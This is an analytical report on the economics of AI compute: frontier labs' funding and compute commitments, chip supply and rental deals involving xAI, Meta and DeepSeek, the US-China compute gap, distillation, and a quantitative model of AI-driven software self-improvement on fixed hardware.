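A company can also sell shares, which lets it spend expected future profits now. Anthropic completed its stock market listing on November 20, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). A private sale at the same time brought the total to about $119.5 billion, at a valuation near $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic may have received less than the total, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*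 (2026) provided for existing shareholders to sell some of their own shares and keep the proceeds. At that valuation, 1% of the company is worth about $15 billion, more than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter.

### A growing share of the world's compute

Companies that raise money this quickly can expand faster than the industry that supplies them, so their share of the world's compute rises. After t years it is

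share = starting share × (companies' growth factor ÷ world's growth factor)ᵗ

In Epoch AI's example, two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's compute. They quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third annually. It reaches 41% after two and a half years (20% × (4/3)^2.5) and 84% after five.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the growth rates. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that world compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, somewhat less than the tripling in the example.

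| Companies' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Share doubles to 40% after | Share reaches 80% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.8 years | 9.7 years |

AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a company that triples its spending in a year gets nearly four times the compute if prices follow that trend. OpenAI's threefold growth in spending therefore fits the first two rows better than the third.

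Patel expects the change to come sooner than in Epoch AI's example. He estimates that the world will add 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI take about 30% of the additions in 2026, 40–50% in 2027 and, if the trend continues, 70–80% in 2028. He concludes that they would control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028.

The companies began 2026 with about 4 gigawatts. At the midpoints of his ranges, they would add 9 gigawatts in 2026, 22 in 2027 and 52 in 2028, finishing with about 88 gigawatts out of a little over 200, or 44% of the electricity. Their share of computing power would be larger, because newer chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation and nearly all of the companies' chips would be new. If a watt installed from 2026 on does four times the work of an older one, that share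 would be slightly more than half. The forecast therefore only just holds on its own assumptions, and most of the increase comes in the final year.

It also requires the companies to bring in about $1.8 trillion of revenue a year, if 40% of 88 gigawatts serves customers at $50 million per megawatt. Their revenue would have to grow a little over threefold a year from $105 billion in August 2026, about as fast as it grew in 2024. But in 2024 they were growing from only $2 billion, and $1.8 trillion would be more than 1.5% of annual world output.

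Patel called an extrapolation to 100 gigawatts "a very aggressive goal". He thought the two companies would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the world's compute, because other buyers can already pay $10–15 million and make a profit running freely available models. If the two companies paid $25 million for every megawatt, they would need to earn $62.5 million from each megawatt serving customers just to cover their compute. He thought they could earn $70–80 million by the end of 2027 if their models kept improving and they could release them.

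### Chips and their price

Once the two companies have most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Josh You estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips grows only about 2.5-fold a year. The world already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, according to Epoch AI, and this spending would have to more than double every year for the companies' compute to keep growing fourfold a year after that point. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

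Higher prices should encourage chip makers to expand, and in theory the incentive is huge. In the interview, Dwarkesh estimated that investing $6 billion in chip factories yields an extra gigawatt of chips every year. Over five years, the first gigawatt runs for five years, the second for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years. At $100 billion per gigawatt-year, $6 billion of factories would lead to $1.5 trillion of revenue.

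Patel replied that data centers, power plants and AI research take much of that revenue, and that suppliers far from the final customer react slowly. For example, Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors in the machines that print the most advanced chips, had only recently accepted that it would need to supply enough for 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. Patel thought demand justified even more, but didn't expect the necessary investment within the next two years.

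When supply can't keep up, extra spending mostly raises prices. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% that year, and thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. Capacity that was available immediately cost far more. Patel estimated that Elon Musk's SpaceX charged Anthropic and Google $25–40 million per megawatt. This includes the data center that Anthropic rents from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. At $40 million, a dollar spent on running compute brings in $1.25 of revenue, even using the highest revenue figure for Anthropic.

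If data center owners can charge that much, their suppliers can raise prices too. Patel expected memory makers to do so quickly and TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, to do so slowly. Some of the surplus from running compute then goes to chip makers and data center owners, which leaves AI companies less to reinvest. But he expected most compute to keep selling for less than $20 million per megawatt through 2027, because buyers usually sign contracts long before anyone builds the data center.

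A general rise in compute prices has little effect on one company's lead over another. If OpenAI spends $50 billion a year and Anthropic $40 billion, OpenAI gets 1.25 times as much compute whether a megawatt costs $12 million or $25 million. The ratio changes when one company has locked in a low price and the other has to buy after prices have risen.

### Models that companies hold back

A better model raises revenue only if customers can use it. Patel pointed out that both companies had kept their strongest models from the public for safety reasons while competitors continued to improve. When this happens, revenue per megawatt stops rising and can fall. If it fell from $50 million to $25 million, each dollar spent on compute to run models would return $1.70 to $2.50 at the usual prices. The company as a whole would earn $10 million per megawatt, no more than the lowest price of compute.

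A company can still use a model it holds back, for instance in AI research. Companies may also choose to give up revenue for research. Patel expected them to devote a smaller share of their compute to customers over time, and thought they had already started. At $50 million in annual revenue per megawatt, a company with 20 gigawatts would give up $100 billion a year by moving 10% of its compute from customers to research. Shareholders may object, although Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to do well by having AI improve its own successors.

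### Two opposite bets

Companies have to order compute years before they know how much they will need. In 2025 OpenAI ordered aggressively and Anthropic held back. Muppidi reports in *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* that OpenAI projected spending about $235 billion on training and running its models through 2028. In December 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that some companies were "YOLO-ing" and taking too much risk. Tae Kim, who quotes the remark in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, took it to refer to OpenAI.

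Investors at first favored Anthropic. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that demand for OpenAI's shares was weaker in early April 2026 because the company had spent so heavily. Anthropic's revenue then grew faster than its supply of compute. Amodei said that rapid growth had greatly increased the company's need for computing power (Parekh, *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*). OpenAI began telling investors that its larger capacity was an advantage, and Kim argued that Anthropic would be hurt by having underestimated demand.

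Patel's figures give rough costs for ordering too much compute and for ordering too little. A company that leases a gigawatt it can't use loses $10–15 billion a year. A company that is a gigawatt short can rent one late at $25 million per megawatt, which costs $10–15 billion a year more than ordering early would have. If it can't find one, it loses $35–40 billion of surplus from customers it turns away. In 2026, then, ordering too little was at least as expensive per year as ordering too much.

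Buying too much compute is a longer-lasting mistake than buying too little, though. A shortage ends when new capacity arrives, but a five-year lease on an unwanted gigawatt costs $50–75 billion in total. The company can use the spare chips for research or rent them out, which recovers much of the cost when compute is scarce but little when every company has ordered too much.

Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's approach. In September 2026, its commitments stood at $517 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion (Parekh, *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*, 2026). By early November, Anthropic reported about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, though this total may not count the same things as the $517 billion. About $121 billion of it is for Google's cloud. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion in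 estimated compute payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). Anthropic also now plans to set up its own data centers (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

These commitments stretch to 2045, so whether Anthropic can afford them depends more on the schedule than on the total. In an update a week later, which raised the total to $900.9 billion, Anthropic said $70.7 billion was due in the 12 months after September and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $70.7 billion is slightly more than four times third-quarter revenue, so if revenue didn't grow, Anthropic would spend all of it on compute. After those 12 months, the commitments average about $117 billion a year through 2030. If compute keeps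 taking the same share of revenue as in the third quarter, Anthropic will need about $200 billion a year in revenue to support them, three times its third-quarter rate.

That is less than one year's growth at its recent pace. But customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic is bound by its compute contracts for years, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. So far customers have stayed, and by the company's own measure, those who were already buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. However, Anthropic took that measure during a boom. On marketplaces where switching is easy, a leading model has lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could survive a poor year or two, but not a long period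 in which its models were second best.

### One leader or two

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic at every stage of the loop, with 2.3 times the revenue and about 1.4 times the power capacity. It also earned $11 million for each megawatt it used for any purpose, compared with $6.4 million for Anthropic. OpenAI's higher revenue did not widen its lead in 2026. By the summer, Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than 50% higher than OpenAI's, and Patel expected the two to end the year with similar amounts of compute.

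The original compute lead was small, since 1.4 times the capacity is worth about three months when capacity grows fourfold a year. A popular product could outweigh it, and demand in early 2026 was strongest for AI that writes software, where Anthropic did especially well. Anthropic then used its higher revenue to buy compute it had failed to order in advance, though at a high price. But it grew more slowly in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to models that customers liked less and to a strong new model from OpenAI.

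A lasting difference in revenue per megawatt would matter much more. Suppose one company earns $50 million from each megawatt serving customers and the other earns $40 million, while both pay the same price for compute and reinvest all their revenue. The ratio of the first company's compute to the second's would then grow by 25% a year, doubling in about three years. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has kept such an advantage for anywhere near three years.

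Outside finance also makes it harder for either company to widen a lead over the other, because lenders and suppliers want to do business with both. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend their lending arrangement to support more than 20 gigawatts for several leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon and Google sell compute to both. OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of $1.25 trillion, not far below Anthropic's, so it could raise similar sums by selling shares. A company that falls behind for a few months can still borrow if lenders expect it to recover.

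The evidence so far fits Anthropic and OpenAI rising together much better than it fits one pulling away from the other. Both are moving ahead of smaller developers, who earn less from each megawatt and can't bid as much for the next one. A small developer also can't get a guarantee like Broadcom's if nobody expects it to repay $35 billion.

How long this balance lasts depends partly on how hard it is to improve algorithms. If it is easy, the company with the best model changes every few months, and the higher revenue moves with the lead. If it is hard, a company that gets ahead keeps its higher revenue for longer and has time to widen the compute ratio by reinvesting. But slow progress would also give makers of cheaper models time to catch up, which would reduce revenue per megawatt for both leaders. They would then have less to reinvest, and the company with the cheaper long-term contracts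 would be better placed to keep growing.

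## xAI, Meta and DeepSeek: when compute and rank come apart

OpenAI began 2026 with more compute than Anthropic and still fell behind it in revenue. Other companies show a larger mismatch between hardware and rank. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had more AI chips than either of them and no model near the top. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with far fewer chips, released models only months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI estimates that the American companies had this much compute at the end of 2025:

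| Company | AI compute in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Meta | 2.3 million owned, perhaps half of it for choosing posts and ads |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million |

### xAI builds Colossus and rents it out

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the Grok models. In 2024 it converted a factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data center called Colossus in 122 days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*. Large data centers can take years. xAI then built Colossus 2, and the two sites held about 550,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026.

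The hardware helped xAI make a competitive model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Grok 4 first when it came out in July 2025. But xAI didn't stay in front, and Fortune (2026) quoted an analyst's estimate that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion.

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. That is $15 billion a year, about twice what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). A few weeks later, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for other SpaceX chips. Anthropic's deal covers about 325,000 chips and Google's about 110,000, so Anthropic's price is roughly $5.30 per chip per hour and Google's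 is roughly $11.50. Google is probably getting newer chips, since xAI filled much of Colossus 1 in 2024.

SpaceX had technical reasons to give up Colossus 1. According to Bloomberg, as cited in Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), the company had planned to train its best model on three sites at once, but signals took too long to travel between Colossus 1 and the others, which are more than ten miles away, and an aging network made the delays worse. iFeng's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026) adds that Colossus 1 mixes several generations of Nvidia chips. Chips in a large training run have to stay in step, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones.

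Counts of H100-equivalents add up peak speeds, so they don't reflect these problems. A mixed cluster can perform far below its total in one big training run and still serve customers well, since each answer needs only a small group of chips. The same building could therefore be worth more to Anthropic than to xAI even if their models were equally popular.

xAI was also losing the people who could use the chips. More than 50 researchers and engineers left after SpaceX took over, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026). Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026) reports that the team responsible for pre-training shrank from over 20 people to fewer than five within a year.

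xAI is only a partial example of a hardware-rich company that failed to lead. Its largest sites were famous, but its total compute was less than half of OpenAI's and probably less than Anthropic's. What it had was far more compute than its revenue could justify.

### Why chips move to whoever earns most from them

Suppose a chip earns its owner $2,000 a year and could earn another company $60,000. Any rent between those amounts leaves both companies better off. The figures for xAI look much like this. Its revenue of $1 billion on about 650,000 H100-equivalents is roughly $1,500 each, while Anthropic pays about $46,000 a year for each chip it rents. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, which used many of its chips to train models that might have earned money later.

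Anthropic could pay so much because it was turning customers away. In early 2026 its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, while it had planned for tenfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). New data centers could not be ready in time, but Colossus 1 was already running, and SpaceX could hand over more than 300 megawatts within a month.

Rental therefore speeds up reinvestment. A company with a popular model can bid for chips in its competitors' data centers instead of waiting for factories to make more. Renting from a competitor also shifts the compute ratio more than buying the same number of new chips, because it reduces the competitor's compute as well. Using the end-of-2025 estimates, moving 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI to Anthropic would raise Anthropic's advantage from about 1.5 times to 3.7 times. If both companies' compute then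 grew fourfold a year, Anthropic's lead would increase from under four months to more than eleven.

The owner gets money it can use to catch up again. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX made $19.6 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, though that includes rockets and satellites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the Colossus 2 site alone had about 1.475 million H100-equivalents by late November, more than twice what xAI had in total a year earlier. But Anthropic and another AI developer, Reflection, use part of that capacity.

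A compute owner that falls behind in AI may find it hard to stop renting out its chips. Revenue in SpaceX's AI division rose from $2.56 billion to $7.56 billion in one quarter, and Anthropic's full rent would be about half of the higher figure. Taking the chips back for Grok would mean giving up assured income for a model that might not sell. In November, Musk warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

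Neither side can fully rely on the arrangement. Musk has said that SpaceX may need the capacity back if compute becomes very scarce, which is also when Anthropic would find it hardest to replace. Anthropic can leave with three months' notice if it finds something cheaper.

### Meta's chips and Meta's models

Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Outside estimates from the middle of that year suggest about half of its compute ran recommender systems, which choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. If that was still true in December, Meta had about 1.15 million H100-equivalents left for its most advanced AI. That is two-thirds of what OpenAI had, so the simple formula for a lead would put Meta about three months behind.

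Meta was further behind. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed developers. Meta responded by spending heavily on people. It invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive to help lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and offered researchers from other companies very large pay packages. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also promised them "industry-leading levels of compute", so having chips helped Meta recruit them.

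At the same time, Meta bought more hardware, signed large contracts to rent compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and nearly doubled its capital spending in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

The spending eventually produced a much better model. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October 2026, and *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling it "our first frontier model." In November, Artificial Analysis scored it at 44, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but had not scored the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. About sixteen months after the reorganization, Meta had a competitive product but was still well short of first place.

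Meta can afford to keep trying because advertising pays for its chips. Its revenue was $64.6 billion in the third quarter, nearly four times Anthropic's, and very little of it depends on having the best language model. A rich company that trails in AI can keep buying compute for years, which weakens the link between leading in AI and being able to buy more compute.

Even so, Meta, like SpaceX, has been tempted to rent out its compute. In July 2026 it was in talks with Anthropic over a deal reportedly worth up to $10 billion over two years. *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new cloud business through which Meta hoped to earn money from its AI infrastructure. The business would make Meta a competitor of Amazon, Microsoft and Google (CNN, *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure*, 2026).

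### What DeepSeek's training bills left out

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. It released a model called V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on math and programming tests, and anyone could download it.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at only $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at a rental price of $2 an hour. The company later said that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules.

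The V3 figure is believable. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The reported chip-hours could supply about 10²⁵ operations at peak speed, so the chips would have needed to run at around a third of that speed, which is normal.

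But the $5.6 million covers only one successful run and, according to DeepSeek's report, excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. At Z.ai and MiniMax, the other two Chinese developers for which figures exist, final training runs took 12–23% of research and training compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, compute for the whole project cost between $24 million and $46 million, not counting salaries.

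A company also needs chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, in servers worth roughly $1.6 billion. If so, DeepSeek was well equipped as well as very good at saving compute. It still had far less compute than OpenAI, which had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the time.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its December 2025 model, says that the model knows less about the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek used less compute to train it. The company planned to fix this by using more compute in training. This is good evidence of the value of compute, since few developers have worked harder to reduce how much they need.

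By late 2026 DeepSeek was one of several strong Chinese developers. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) cite GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both from other Chinese companies, as the latest impressive open-weight models. DeepSeek was also moving toward Chinese hardware. TechNode reported in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

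Training on such chips is harder. Epoch AI describes their software as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Their progress in training on Chinese chips is disputed. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

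### A gap of months in models and a much larger one in chips

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted in spring 2025 that China would probably match American models that year but remain behind in total compute. China did remain behind in compute, and its models came close to matching American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In May 2026, the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, were four months behind the best closed ones.

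The hardware gap is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling equipment on each roof from satellite images and used the amount of heat it could remove to work out how much power the computers inside could use. From that and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or 5% to 6% if Epoch AI's higher figure for Colossus 2 from later in November is right.

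Huawei's sales suggest that China does not make up for its smaller sites by having more of them. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, less than half of what OpenAI alone had three months earlier.

The size of the gap depends on what one measures:

| Measure | American figure ÷ Chinese figure |
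|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centers, 2026 | 2.3 |
| Compute at Colossus 2 and at Horinger | 14 |
| Usable high-speed memory for new chips, Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 | 73 |
| The same, 2028 | 11 |

China has plenty of electricity and buildings but lacks advanced chips. The main obstacle to making them in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to get nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei in 2026 and nine times as much in 2028. Multiplying these ratios by Epoch's figures for the gap in memory supply gives Nvidia about 200 times as much newly made computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. The gap would narrow because Huawei would get much more memory, even as it fell further behind in computing power per gigabyte.

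The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and these figures are the main argument for keeping the restrictions. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so that shipment would have more than four times the peak computing power of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026.

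American export controls mainly restrict where chips go. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that they don't limit how much computing power Chinese customers can rent on advanced chips in other countries. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much those customers rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't enforce its policy unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers. Chinese developers also have Nvidia chips that they bought legally or smuggled in. They can therefore use more compute than Huawei's output suggests, though how much more is unknown.

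### How a lead leaks

A follower with less compute can stay close to the leader if it doesn't have to repeat the leader's work. The simplest way to avoid repeating that work is to read about it. DeepSeek described V3's design in detail and released the model itself, so other developers, including the leaders, could copy both.

Staff know things that nobody publishes. A researcher who changes jobs can't legally take the code, but remembers which ideas worked and which experiments wasted a month. Meta bought some of this knowledge with its pay packages, and the people who left xAI probably spread some of xAI's.

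A given result also gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within eighteen months. At the average rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's running budget can afford the leader's present results in ln(10) ÷ ln(13) years, or about eleven months, though the leader will have better results by then.

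Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, is more direct. It saves compute because finding a good answer often takes most of the compute. If a weak model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, it needs about 100 attempts to produce each correct answer it can learn from, while a strong model that succeeds half the time needs about two.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers trained one copy of an open 32-billion-parameter model by large-scale reinforcement learning and another on examples from R1, their larger model. The first copy solved 47% of the problems in a high-school math competition, and the second solved 73%. The second also took much less compute to train, not counting the compute used to train R1. But the paper concludes that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

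### How much distillation explains

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

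Using competitors' models to train one's own is common outside China. According to Huxiu, xAI spent months training its coding model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. When Anthropic cut off its access, xAI's engineers continued through personal accounts and an intermediary until at least mid-May 2026. Musk has also acknowledged that xAI partly used OpenAI's models to train Grok.

The xAI case counts against distillation as a full explanation of Chinese developers' progress. xAI had a strong American model to learn from and probably had many more chips than DeepSeek, but it still didn't catch up. If copying answers were enough, xAI should have been among the closest followers. Chinese developers must have been doing something else well too, and DeepSeek's published designs are good evidence of this.

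A follower also needs a capable model before training on another model's answers helps much. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens before turning it into R1. Buying that much text from a leading developer at $10 per million tokens would cost $148 million, so distillation mostly helps with the later stages of training. These stages have become more important since 2024, which may be why the dispute has grown.

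Epoch AI's earlier guess was that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it, which falls between the two positions. If that is right, distillation explains much of why followers are so close, but not all of it.

### Do these cases refute the value of compute?

Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of the leader's compute, and both developers' compute grows fourfold a year. If only hardware mattered, the Chinese developer would be 20 months behind. If algorithms also improve sixfold a year for everyone, the lag falls to just under nine months. If distillation then makes the Chinese developer's compute three times as effective, the lag falls to about four and a half months.

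The observed lags of four to seven months are in the same range. This supports the formula only weakly, because the tenfold ratio is an illustration and the other numbers are uncertain. But a lag of a few months is compatible with compute being very valuable, because when the whole field moves quickly, even a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of less than a year.

Meta's rank is harder to explain by compute, but effective compute depends on both the number of chips and how efficiently a company uses them, and Meta seems to have been weak in efficiency. If one company has a million chips and another has two million but uses them a quarter as efficiently, the second has the equivalent of 500,000. Such differences are plausible, since Mertens and colleagues found that models from a single company could differ more than fortyfold in efficiency. If the second company doubled its chips to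 four million, its effective compute would also double, but it would only match the first company's.

Anthropic agreed to pay $15 billion a year to rent more chips, even though it already had one of the best models and some of the best researchers. Compute was worth more to Anthropic than to xAI because Anthropic had better uses for it. The evidence is therefore much more consistent with compute and talent strengthening each other than with talent replacing compute.

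How fast ideas spread determines whether compute or algorithms decide the ranking. If every good method reaches every developer within weeks, they all have similar algorithms, and the one with the most chips should lead. If methods stay secret, a company with better ones can beat a company with more hardware until competitors learn or rediscover them. Secrets last longer when algorithms are hard to improve, because competitors are less likely to find the same idea independently. A hard-to-find algorithm therefore protects the company that has it, even if that company has less compute.

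### When leaders keep their best models to themselves

A model that nobody outside the company can use is very hard to distill. Leading developers have now withheld several of their strongest models, including the one OpenAI used for the Navier–Stokes problem. This should slow followers down, but they can still hire staff from the leading developers and learn from published results that a problem is solvable.

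Partial secrecy has worked poorly. When OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly so that competitors couldn't train on the full version. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Anthropic's attempt to shut out xAI failed because a company that sells to millions of people can't easily tell which of them work for a competitor.

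Withholding the whole model should work better, but the usual comparisons would not detect it because they measure the gap between the best open model and the best model on sale. If open models are four months behind the best model on sale, and the leader has had a better model in private for three months, its real lead over open models is closer to seven months. The gap between public models could even shrink while the leader's private lead grows.

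The leader also gives up revenue when it withholds a model. Followers can still distill the older models it sells and learn freely from each other's open models.

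## A model of AI that improves its own software on fixed hardware

A company can use a model for its own AI research even if it withholds the model from customers. If that research leads to a better model, the better model can do more research, and the company may not need new chips to continue this loop. If the loop makes AI progress accelerate while hardware stays fixed, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether one could happen.

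Eth and Davidson start from an AI that can do every task in AI research. They estimate that the compute used to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number will reach millions within a few years. The number rises because the best model size grows only as the square root of training compute, so a project with 100 times the compute can run ten times as many copies. They guess that this much extra labor could shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. Progress after that depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

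### How the loop works

Let A be the quality of the software and C the amount of hardware. Doubling A means that the same chips can do twice as much research, either because they run twice as many AIs or because the AIs are smarter. Total research effort is A × C, and software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (A × C)^λ

The exponent λ describes how well research divides among many workers. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. At λ = 0.6, for example, twice the effort gives only 1.52 times the progress.

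The exponent β measures the difficulty of algorithmic improvement. If β is zero, each further 10% improvement takes the same effort. The higher β is, the faster the required effort rises as software gets better.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β) × C^λ

Better software does more research, which raises the growth rate through λ. It also means that researchers have already found the easier improvements, which lowers the growth rate through β. On fixed hardware, growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if λ/β is above 1. Growth is exponential if the two are equal and slows down if λ is less than β.

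Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the doublings instead require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each doubling then takes a quarter less time than the one before, so an infinite number would fit into eight months, but some physical limit would stop the process earlier.

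Software progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. If the first doubling takes a month and λ/β is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in ten months. If λ/β is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Both examples leave out duplicated effort, and including it would bring the two paths closer together.

### Estimates of λ/β

The ratio λ/β is roughly the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate it from the work of human scientists, by comparing how much the software in a field improved with how much the field grew. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, all but the last from Epoch AI:

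| Field | Central estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is especially rough. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the 7% yearly growth in American programmers and computer science graduates.

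Image recognition is the most relevant of these fields because it relies on neural networks, as language models do. Its figure covers only training efficiency. Eth and Davidson thought that better prompting, fine-tuning and tools might double the ratio, and that new capabilities might double it again, so their best guess was 1 to 4. They lowered this to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year.

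On a logarithmic scale, the middle of that range is exactly 1, the dividing line between acceleration and slowdown, so the estimates don't settle which would happen. They also rest on a weak measure of research effort, the number of people publishing papers, which ignores how good the researchers are and how much compute each one has. Some past efficiency gains also came from larger training runs, which increased the transformer's advantage, and these gains stop when hardware stops growing.

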